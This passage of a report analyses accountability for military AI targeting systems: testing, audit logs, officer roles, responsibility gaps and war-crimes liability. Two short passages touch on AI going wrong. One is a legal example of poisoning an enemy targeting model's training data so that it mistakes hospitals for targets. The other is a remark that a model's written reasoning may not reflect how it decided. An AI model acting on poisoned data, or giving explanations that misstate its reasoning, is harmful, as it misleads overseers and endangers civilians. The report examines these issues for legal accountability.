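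The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it. The laws of war still apply, but officials could remove some of the checks that show whether a system can be used in compliance with them.

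In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the January strategy implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

Experts disagree about how much to change the directive. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which could bring software such as Maven under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours updating the existing definitions. The most important question for decision-support systems is whether a new version keeps the exclusion for systems that are not weapons.

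### Named officers in Australia and Britain

Australia's 2025 policy on AI in defence requires a named Accountable Officer to answer for the use of AI. Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in November 2024, requires defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. It covers AI in general, including decision-support systems as well as weapons. A British officer responsible for a whole organisation can set standards, but may never have seen the system that later fails.

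Naming an officer helps only if that officer sees the test results and can stop the system. Officers also change jobs every few years, often before a fault is discovered, so each needs to give their successor a written list of known problems. Naming one person for each engagement, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, would make it clear whom to question about a particular strike. But on a day with 1,000 targets, one commander could be the named person for hundreds of them without having chosen the model or the threshold. An army therefore needs a named officer for the system as well as one for each strike.

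The US strategy also gives each of its seven flagship projects a "single accountable leader". The Department of War measures these projects every month by how quickly they deploy AI, so their leaders answer mainly for delay. The strategy doesn't give them similar credit for finding a dangerous fault and delaying deployment until it is fixed.

### What testing should show

Tests often measure how well a model finds the things an army wants to attack. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an April 2026 article on the legal website Just Security, argued that these tests omit protected emblems such as the red cross and red crescent, which mark medical units and vehicles. A model trained to recognise only types of military vehicle has no label for an ambulance. It may classify one as a lorry, and a simple test of vehicle recognition might count that as correct.

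A useful test would include images of marked ambulances and hospitals seen from above, at an angle and partly covered by dust or snow. It would also use every sensor the system relies on, because a painted cross that is clear in daylight may not show up in a thermal image. Testers would record how often the system listed a protected object as a target and how often it warned the user about the emblem. Collecting such images costs little compared with building the system, so an army would struggle to argue legally that the check was not feasible.

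Passing the emblem test would not be enough, since most schools, homes and bakeries have no emblem. Testers should also measure what share of the system's flags are wrong where the army will use it, and how it handles old data, conflicting reports and decoys. They need to test the people using it too, for example with planted errors. Human Rights Watch warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, which turns the battlefield into a testing ground. It also warns that data from one war may be a poor guide to another.

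### What an audit record needs

An audit record is a preserved log of the data, model version, output and human decisions that led to an action. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator would need at least these fields:

| Field | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Times of the target's listing, each review and the strike | The order of events and the time spent on each decision |
| Origin, date and margin of error of each piece of data | Whether the evidence was old, or two reports came from one source |
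| Model version, settings and threshold, and who last changed them | Whether an update or a lower threshold produced the flag |
| The user's query and the full output as displayed | What the reviewer could have known |
| The legal review, test results and conditions in force | Whether the army used the system outside its approved limits |
| The people involved and the evidence each of them opened | Who checked what |
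| Each approval or refusal, with reasons and legal advice | Whether anyone raised doubts, and who overruled them |
| The weapon, the expected civilian harm and the observed result | How far the estimate was wrong |
| Every later change to the record | Whether someone altered it after the strike |

In the hypothetical bakery strike, such a record would show whether anyone had opened the message saying the building was probably a bakery, and whether the software had hidden the date of the footage.

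The army must keep each old version of the model as well as the log. If it installs a new version every month and deletes the previous one, investigators can't rerun the case to see whether the error recurs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve the models' written reasoning. That would help, but a language model's written explanation does not always match how it reached its answer.

Technical logs can also leave out legal authority. AI agents are systems that act towards a goal without approval for each action. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols for these agents can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who was legally responsible for it or whether someone had validly granted that authority. A military record therefore needs the name of the authorising officer and the order that gave the officer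 that power, as well as the login.

### International commitments

The broadest set of commitments between states is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States developed in 2023. By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed it (West 2024, *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*). The declaration calls on states to ensure that their personnel use AI with "appropriate care", that defence staff can audit how developers built a system, and that users' training reduces automation bias. It covers military AI in general, including decision support, but is not legally binding.

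Canada and Portugal took charge of a working group to put the parts on accountability into practice. "Appropriate care" is not an established legal standard. West interprets it as requiring conscious decisions informed by the system's function, the user's training, the target, the surroundings and the law. Armed forces could base training and discipline on that interpretation, but an outside body would still need agreed tests and records to judge whether they had taken appropriate care.

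In June 2026, states, experts and campaigners discussed military AI at informal UN exchanges in Geneva, which do not create legal duties. Human Rights Watch urged states to start developing common practices for testing, legal review, auditing and review after an attack.

The November 2026 review conference on conventional weapons gave no mandate for a treaty, so new binding rules depend on the expert group's drafting. That drafting will cover only autonomous weapons unless states widen its scope.

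| Measure | Is it binding? | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, on states that have joined the protocol | Disputed, but probably yes for targeting software |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only within the US department, which can waive the senior review | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Australian and British AI policies | Only within each country's defence organisation | Yes, as policies on AI in general |
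| Political Declaration | No | Yes |
| UN exchanges of June 2026 | No | Yes, as a subject of discussion |
| Conventional weapons talks | No new rules yet | No |

The table leaves out the general rules of humanitarian law, which bind armed forces whatever software they use.

### Notifying legislatures

A weakness of internal policies is that the organisation that wants the system also checks it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, by Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), proposes requiring governments to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information. They would have to do so within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for an offensive cyber operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would set out the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had assessed proportionality. The committee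 could question those officials in private and publish an edited summary.

The short deadline has a precedent in US law, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as those to kill or capture particular people. For military cyber operations, the law requires only a briefing every three months. Malik and colleagues suggest amending that rule to require a notice for each deployment.

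Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in the United States, Britain, Australia, France, Germany and India, and found that at most one, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for covert intelligence operations. The laws that give such bodies access to secrets often bar them from examining particular operations. Australia's committee may not review them at all, and Britain's needs the prime minister's agreement that an operation is no longer under way. Canada offers a better model, because a minister who blocks a review must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends.

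The proposal is promising but narrow. The 72 hours run from authorisation, so an attack may be over before the committee hears of it. The proposal would also not cover Maven or Lavender, which support human decisions and are not offensive cyber systems. Extending it to every AI-assisted strike would overwhelm a committee during a campaign like the one in Iran. A more sensible rule would require an army to notify the committee when it first uses a decision-support system for targeting, moves it to a new theatre or changes it materially. The committee could then ask for the legal review and test results while there was still time to change the system's limits.

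### The cost in speed

Supporters of faster adoption object that every review and signature slows a force whose enemy may require neither. A unit under rocket fire can't wait for a committee. Delay can also lead to deaths when a new model is better than the old one, because an army that takes a year to approve an update keeps making the old model's mistakes in the meantime.

Most of these duties take no time during an attack. Lawyers and testers do their work before a system is fielded, software can log most of the record automatically, and a committee can read a notice while operations continue. If testing an update and checking the results took three days, a model due within 30 days would arrive within 33. A real emergency may justify a waiver, provided a named person signs it, limits its duration and orders the skipped tests afterwards.

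The objection is stronger for checks on individual targets, where minutes can matter. The law already allows for this, because what counts as a feasible precaution depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot choose a faster system and then use the resulting time pressure to excuse the checks it skipped. Troops under fire may have only seconds, but a headquarters that uses AI to plan many more strikes has chosen its pace and can slow down or add reviewers.

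## Whether AI leaves harms for which nobody is responsible

Named officers and complete records help an investigator find out who was at fault. Some philosophers argue that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, however good the records are. They call this a responsibility gap.

### The argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term and starts from an ordinary rule about machines. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user could have expected that. Similarly, an operating manual tells users what a machine will do, and with that knowledge they take over both control and responsibility. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower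 and leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The maker could not predict what the lifts had learned, and nobody in the building chose it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. An aircraft run by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is not clear who should stand trial for the machine's act. Together the two papers give this argument:

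1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could foresee it.
2. Nobody who builds, deploys or operates a learning system has enough control over what it does, or enough foresight.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the system itself.
4. Some harms from learning systems therefore have nobody responsible for them.

Sparrow adds that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the people it kills. Otherwise, it treats its enemies like vermin and leaves their relatives with no explanation. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and morality and law will have to adapt to the gap.

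### Control and foresight

People are often to blame for harm they did not foresee, because they should have looked. In the bakery example, if a drone was free and nobody sent it to check the building, the attackers' ignorance was part of their fault. Miller (2025) accordingly holds politicians and commanders responsible if they used a weapon when they knew, or should have known, that its effects were unpredictable. A responsibility gap therefore exists only if nobody could have discovered the danger with reasonable effort.

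Sparrow argues that programmers are not to blame if they warned buyers that the weapon might hit the wrong targets. Blaming them for what a machine later learns would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that miss, and that an officer who deploys a merely unpredictable weapon would be responsible for its errors too. But if a weapon really chose its own targets, the officer would no longer control it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be blamed.

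The argument depends heavily on whether software can "choose" in this strong sense. Sparrow leaves the question open and says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that this picture of autonomous weapons is incoherent. Either way, a system that ranks people by their phone data does not seem to choose in Sparrow's sense, so this part of the argument does not apply to today's target lists.

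Matthias's version applies even to machines without a will of their own. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which people can test from outside but cannot read like a list of rules. If the network also learns while it works, it has to make errors to improve. This is a good reason to worry about weapons that keep changing in the field, but an army can avoid much of the problem. Miller points out that a weapon is more predictable if its users prevent it from learning during a mission. Someone then decides between missions whether to install each update.

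### Unpredictable strikes and predictable error rates

In a footnote, Matthias considers whether statistics could close the responsibility gap. Matthias dismisses them as no use in deciding who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But such figures matter a great deal to the person deciding whether to install a thousand lifts.

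Suppose tests show that a targeting system misidentifies one target in 1,000, and that its errors are independent of each other. Nobody can tell whether the next strike will be a mistake, but over 13,500 strikes, the number in the US campaign in Iran, the system would make 13.5 mistakes on average. The chance of it making none is 0.999¹³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 700,000. A commander who begins such a campaign cannot say afterwards that wrong strikes were unforeseeable. The commander has to answer for accepting about 13 of them and for what was done to reduce the number, even if accepting them was justified because every alternative was worse.

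The same reasoning applies to Lavender, if the Israeli officers' account is right. Given the 10% error rate in the sample, whoever approved its wide use could have expected thousands of mistakes, even without knowing which names would be wrong. Tests can also reveal how systems differ in risk before anyone chooses one. Drinkall concludes from the simulated wars that choosing a language model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The models in that study are now old, but an army could run the same comparison on new ones.

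Some risks remain unforeseeable, such as failures that no reasonable test would have revealed. But an army that never tested its system in the region where it fights cannot claim that its errors were unforeseeable, because it could have measured the error rate there.

### Blaming the machine

Few people dispute that it makes no sense to blame today's AI systems. Sparrow argues that docking a machine's wages, restraining it or destroying it would not count as punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move people to pity, and to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier. Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the idea that a robot could never be a proper subject of punishment, but that dispute concerns future robots, not software that produces target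 lists.

### When a person approves

Sparrow accepts that having a human approve every attack avoids the problem for now, but doubts that this arrangement will last, because battles are getting faster and enemies can jam the links to human operators. Even with approval, a version of the problem remains. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who decides to fire but relies on the software's identification of the target, because the display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. An officer who approves a target in Maven is in much the same position.

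Matthias has little faith in human checkers and rejects the idea that an expert should verify each result from a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because hospitals would use the program precisely where they had no expert.

This goes too far for targeting, because headquarters do have analysts who can check a target. A reviewer whose refusal stops the strike has control, though perhaps not enough knowledge. A reviewer who had half an hour and the footage but did not look at it is responsible for a careless approval. If the reviewer had two minutes and no footage, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set up the work that way. There would be a gap in responsibility only if the senior officers who set it up also had no reason to know the process was failing.

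### Replies to the argument

Some critics place responsibility with whoever sends the system into action. Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders control whether an autonomous weapon does harm. If deploying it risks harm and holding it back does not, the commander controls the outcome by giving or withholding the order, whatever happens inside the machine. The best objection is that Himmelreich deals only with control and sets foresight aside. A commander whom a supplier had misled about the error rate would control the outcome without knowing the risk. The argument also covers only commanders with a real choice. A captain whose headquarters runs on Maven cannot choose to work without it, so the choice lay with the officials who adopted Maven.

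Miller spreads responsibility more widely, so that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew of the danger share it with the authorities who deployed the weapon. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, the international lawyer Khachatryan proposes that armies record these shares in a "responsibility matrix" stored in the system's logs.

The more people share responsibility, the easier it is for each of them to pass it on. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a Dutch report on drone swarms, describes how this happens. Designers say they built only an early framework, data scientists say they chose the best metrics, and testers say the system met its requirements. Managers say they relied on expert advice, and operators say the system acted by itself. A responsibility matrix makes such excuses harder if people agree on it before anything goes wrong. But if everyone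 did take proper care, nobody is at fault.

A different reply is that the responsibility gap is no wider than in other large organisations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that long before AI, bureaucracies and companies caused harm without a clear culprit, a situation scholars call the "problem of many hands". Longo cites Ekelhof's finding that even without autonomous systems, no single person had full control at any point in the targeting cycle.

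Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 paper Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, conclude that some responsibility gaps are acceptable. Bridges occasionally collapse through nobody's fault, and society tolerates this as long as engineers have taken all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if it reduced the total risk, kept the risk to each person as low as possible and failed as rarely as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming what needs to be proved, because lawyers still disagree about whether AI can have standards of reasonable care like those for bridges. The comparison is also weak because people who cross a bridge benefit from it and can vote for better inspections, while the people a targeting system puts at risk usually have no say in how it works.

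People can also take responsibility without being at fault. Nyholm and Lang, writing with Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby about medical AI, accept that opaque systems create responsibility gaps and propose that those involved voluntarily take some moral responsibility for harms for which they are not strictly blameworthy. After a strike in which nobody was careless, a general could explain publicly what happened, apologise to the family and make sure engineers corrected the system. Victims need these things whoever was at fault. But the proposal depends on goodwill, and a general who will never meet the family has less reason to show it than a doctor who will see the patient again. A quick apology could also end an inquiry before it found a real fault.

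Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two others: "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments". The distinction is useful in targeting because a missing log and a reviewer who cannot stop a strike need different fixes.

The decision-support systems now in use probably seldom cause harm for which nobody at all is responsible, because someone chose the threshold, the region and the pace of work, and usually had some evidence about the risks. More often, several people are probably partly at fault and nobody can prove how much each of them knew.

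### Four gaps

Blame is not the only thing that can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Developers, analysts and a commander all take proper care, but the model mistakes a new type of greenhouse for a radar shelter |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to one another | An intelligence officer cannot tell a colleague why the software ranked one man third and another 300th |
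| Public accountability | An explanation from public officials to a body that can question them | A minister cannot tell parliament how the army selects targets because a contractor keeps the method secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | A crew knows the law but uses a new weapon unlawfully, because of poor training and pressure from superiors |

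The last example comes from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. Active responsibility is about preventing future harm, while the other three concern explanation or blame for what people have already done. Active responsibility can also fail because people do not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, as with an engineer who thinks only about detection rates.

Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps in responsibility. Trade secrecy can keep an explanation from users even when the engineers fully understand the system. The gap in public accountability widens when officials leave decisions to programmers, data analysts and private contractors, whose work parliaments seldom examine.

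Closing one gap may leave the others open. Software that explained every ranking would help the intelligence officer answer a colleague, but parliament would learn nothing if the explanations stayed secret. A law that made suppliers pay for every error would give families money without telling them why their relatives died. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call faith in a single technical or legal fix "solutionism". They would design the whole organisation, including its software, for meaningful human control.

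### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who could not have prevented the harm. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and a misleading reading suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the backup pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

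In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. US news reports focused on the pilots, but Airbus knew before the crash that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on that aircraft.

After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off.

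Elish does not claim that the plant operators and pilots were blameless. They made serious mistakes, but less attention went to the designers, managers and regulators who had made those mistakes more likely. This does not happen after every accident. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. By the time the public heard about it, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly immediately after a highly publicised accident. Elish's few chosen cases cannot show how often this happens, and they concern American press coverage more than court decisions.

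The risk in targeting is that a rule requiring a person to approve every strike also provides a person to blame for every error. Longo, citing research by Green, warns that such rules may shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability together. A reviewer who has the accountability without the authority is in a crumple zone even before an error occurs.

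In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) fears that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. A commander who says that the machine chose the target may still need to explain who approved it.

### An invented case

An inquiry can blame one person too much and others too little. Suppose a headquarters uses software to find rocket launchers. The supplier's latest update removes the date of each image from the reviewers' screens to make room for a larger map, and the reviewers cannot open the original footage. A colonel then doubles their quota, which cuts the time for each review from 12 minutes to six. A lieutenant approves a strike on a launcher in a farmyard, but the image is three days old and the launcher has gone. The strike kills four people loading a lorry.

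The inquiry finds that the lieutenant failed to verify the target, and her career ends. She has become a moral crumple zone, because she takes the blame even though she could not see the date or the footage and had no reason to think this target was different from the others.

The inquiry then turns to the system. The supplier says the contract did not mention dates. The testers say the update met every requirement. The colonel says the general wanted more targets, and the general says experts had approved the software. The inquiry concludes that nobody could have predicted this error, so nobody above the lieutenant is responsible.

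That conclusion is wrong too. Two weeks earlier, a reviewer on another shift had told the colonel in writing that the dates had disappeared. The colonel could not have known which target would be out of date, but could have expected that some would be. The colonel could also have restored the old version or lowered the quota. The supplier's designers should have asked the reviewers before removing information they relied on. Most of the blame belongs to the colonel and the designers, whether or not a court could convict any of them of a crime.

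Suppose instead that the screen showed the dates, the footage was available and the lieutenant had an hour. The software mistook a new type of crop sprayer for a launcher, and so did every analyst who looked at it. If no reasonable test would have included that machine, nobody deserves blame for the four deaths, and there is a real culpability gap. The army can still tell the families what happened and add the sprayer to its tests. If it does not update the tests and the software makes the same mistake again, someone will be to blame.

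## Criminal responsibility of operators and commanders

The colonel and the designers deserve most of the blame for the farmyard strike, but a court might acquit them all. Criminal law punishes individuals only for offences defined in advance, and carelessness is often not enough to convict someone of a war crime.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, knew of no prosecution over an AI-supported strike, and there appear to have been none since. The nearest case is at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. The allegations include responsibility, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu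 and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that a trial could let the court examine AI targeting, but the case is not a prosecution over AI, and Israel disputes the court's jurisdiction. A UN mission's war-crime finding on the Minab school strike is not a prosecution either. Lawyers therefore have to reason from cases about snipers, gunners and militia leaders.

### What a prosecutor must prove

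A prosecutor has to prove a criminal act, connect the accused to it and show that the accused had the required state of mind.

The *Rome Statute* (1998), which created the ICC, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians who are not taking part in hostilities, or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Neither crime requires a death, so firing a missile that fails to explode can be a crime. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that the parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I do require death or serious injury.

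This difference matters most for people who fail to act. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon programmed to attack tanks that attacks a bus full of civilians instead. A supervisor who could stop it but does nothing might be guilty under the protocol's definition but not under the Rome Statute's, because legal systems that treat an omission like an act tend to do so only for crimes defined by their result. The act is easier to prove with a decision-support system, because an officer who approves a strike has plainly launched an attack.

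An attack can be criminal even when the software locates the target correctly. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool to locate Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, from his phone calls. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) reports that officers approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. A prosecutor would need to understand what the officers expected to happen to the people in those buildings and how much military advantage they expected from killing Biari, but not how the tool worked.

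The person guilty of a crime may be far from the attack. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes a cyber specialist who secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. The enemy's own weapons then strike the hospitals, as the specialist intended. Because the crew who deployed the weapons know nothing of the sabotage, the obvious suspect is the specialist, even though the specialist fired no weapon.

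The further a person's conduct is from a strike, the harder it is to prove its connection to the harm. A programmer may have made the decisive choice years before the strike, and dozens of people may have changed the system since. Bo expects courts to ask what harm the developer or user could have foreseen, but warns that this may be impossible to determine if the model is opaque.

### Intent, knowledge and "wilful" attacks

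Unless a crime's definition provides otherwise, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Someone who blows up an airliner to collect insurance on the cargo does not want the crew to die but knows that they will, which counts as intent. Knowing only that people might die is not enough. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), Article 30 excludes both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. The ICC confirmed this narrow reading in its case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga.

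Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to "wilfully" attack civilians and cause death or serious injury. In the leading case, *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted a Bosnian Serb general over the sniping and shelling of civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The judges adopted the ICRC's explanation that "wilfully" covers a person who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". This includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence, where someone acts without thinking about the consequences.

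Other judgments have accepted recklessness for other crimes. In 2004 the tribunal held in the case of Radoslav Brđanin that "reckless disregard of the substantial likelihood" of damage was enough for the crime of destroying religious buildings (passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network). But Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that such judgments make recklessness sufficient for war crimes in general under customary law, and questions how much authority tribunals have to shape that law.

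The verdict can therefore depend on which court hears the case. The ICC applies its own statute, while a national court applies its country's law, which may follow either standard or neither. The United States and Israel have joined neither treaty, although the ICC claims jurisdiction over their citizens for crimes committed on its members' territory.

Whichever standard applies, judges usually have to infer the accused's state of mind from what happened. In Sarajevo, according to the ICTY's summary, the victims were at funerals, on trams, in ambulances or tending their gardens, mostly in daylight, and in most cases the attackers could easily tell that they were civilians. A machine-scored target list makes this inference harder, because an officer can point to the score as the reason for each strike. But the system may also have recorded that the officer approved the strike without opening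 the file.

Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, sees a responsibility gap wherever a human relies on an algorithm. This claim is too broad, because people can act on an algorithm's output while knowing or suspecting that it is wrong.

### Mistake of fact

An officer who attacks civilians after misreading a target list will usually plead a mistake of fact. As Scharf and Bazzy explain, the officer meant to strike the chosen target but was wrong about what it was. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, such a mistake excuses the accused only if it removes the mental element of the crime. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, so an honest belief that the people in a building are combatants will normally remove that element, even if the belief is foolish.

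The Galić judgment is stricter. If there was doubt about the victim's status, the prosecution must show that no reasonable person in the same circumstances could have believed that the victim was a combatant. The judges wrote that the attacker must have been aware, or "should have been aware", that the victims were civilians. That phrase sounds like negligence, which the same judgment excludes. One way to reconcile the two passages is to treat a wildly unreasonable claimed belief as evidence that the accused did not hold it, or had seen the risk and accepted it.

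Whether it is reasonable to rely on a machine depends on what the user knew about its limits. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (2026) proposes that operators should be able to explain why the system recommended a target and what it cannot tell apart, such as a fighter carrying a weapon and a civilian carrying a shovel. This test would help a court decide whether an operator's reliance was reasonable.

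An operator's reliance on the system is easiest to defend if the army had tested it in that region, an independent source confirmed its output and nothing on the screen contradicted it. Reliance becomes unreasonable if the operator knew that the system had made the same mistake the week before, or that the army had approved it only for deserts and was using it in a city. A high score from the system does not make such reliance reasonable unless the operator had good reason to think that such scores were usually right.

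An operator who had only 20 seconds for a review can argue that a reasonable person in that position would have made the same mistake. A worse review process therefore gives the operator a stronger defence. Whoever set the time limit without an urgent reason cannot use this defence in the same way.

Courts treat mistakes about the law differently and rarely accept them as an excuse. An officer who knows that a man is a ministry clerk but thinks that every government employee is a lawful target has understood the facts but misunderstood the law.

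### One strike and four states of mind

Suppose a decision-support system gives a taxi company's ground-floor office a score of 91 out of 100 as an enemy drone-control post. The office has tall aerials and constant radio traffic, and young men come and go all night. An operator with authority to approve the strike does so, and it kills six people. Whether she is criminally guilty depends on what she was thinking when she approved it.

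If she has read transcripts of the radio calls, which are about fares and airport pick-ups, she knows the place is a taxi office. If she still approves the strike because her unit is behind on its quota, she commits a war crime under every standard, and the software's score is no defence.

Suppose she has not seen the transcripts, but a colleague tells her that the aerials look like a taxi firm's. She thinks there is a 40% chance that he is right. A translator could settle the question in 20 minutes and the strike is not urgent, but she approves it without checking. Under Article 30 a court would probably acquit her, because she did not mean to hit civilians or know that she would. If "wilful" includes recklessness, she is guilty, because she saw a serious risk and took it for no good reason.

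In another version, nobody has warned her. She has half an hour and could open the transcripts with one click, but the system has been right all week and it doesn't occur to her to look. She is negligent, and neither Article 30 nor the ICRC's explanation of "wilfully" covers negligence, although a prosecutor could try to use the words "should have been aware" from the Galić judgment. Her army could still punish her for neglecting her duty.

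Finally, suppose she does everything she should. She reads the transcripts, but the translator has mistaken the drivers' slang for instructions to drone pilots, and a usually reliable informant confirms that reading. She has no reason to doubt the output, so she would be criminally liable only under a rule that ignored fault altogether.

| The operator | Article 30 | "Wilful", including recklessness | A negligence standard | Strict liability |
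|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the output was wrong | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Suspected it | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Should have checked | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Had no reason to doubt | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |

The two right-hand columns are proposals, not current law on unlawful attacks.

### Command responsibility

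A commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit, even if the commander did not order them. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* sets out the conditions for military commanders, and the ICTY applied a similar rule.

Command responsibility requires a superior whose subordinates have committed a crime. Article 28 covers crimes by "forces" under the commander's authority. The operator in the taxi example belongs to those forces, but the software does not in any ordinary sense, because lawyers class even the most advanced autonomous weapon as a means of warfare.

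Command responsibility requires a superior to have effective control, which means the practical ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Formal rank is neither necessary nor sufficient. Software fits the prevention part of this condition well, because a commander who can switch a system off has more power over it than over any soldier, but nobody can punish software.

The superior must also have known about the crimes or, under Article 28, "should have known". The ICTY's narrower rule required that the superior knew or "had reason to know". Its appeal judges rejected a negligence standard in the case of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, requiring that information giving notice of the crimes was actually available to the superior. Malik and colleagues point out that a system acting at machine speed may produce no such information before the harm occurs. Article 28 is more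 lenient towards civilian superiors such as ministers, who must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

Even then, the superior is guilty only if they failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent the crimes, stop them or refer them for investigation. Troops led by Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. The ICC's appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to control troops in another country. The measures are easier to list for software: the commander can suspend the system, raise the threshold or restore an earlier version.

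### When no subordinate committed a crime

Command responsibility depends on someone else having committed a crime. Rethinking SLIC, a website on criminal law, notes that if the "primary perpetrator" is a machine without a guilty mind, there may be no underlying crime for the commander to answer for. The same difficulty arises when the subordinate is a person who made an honest mistake.

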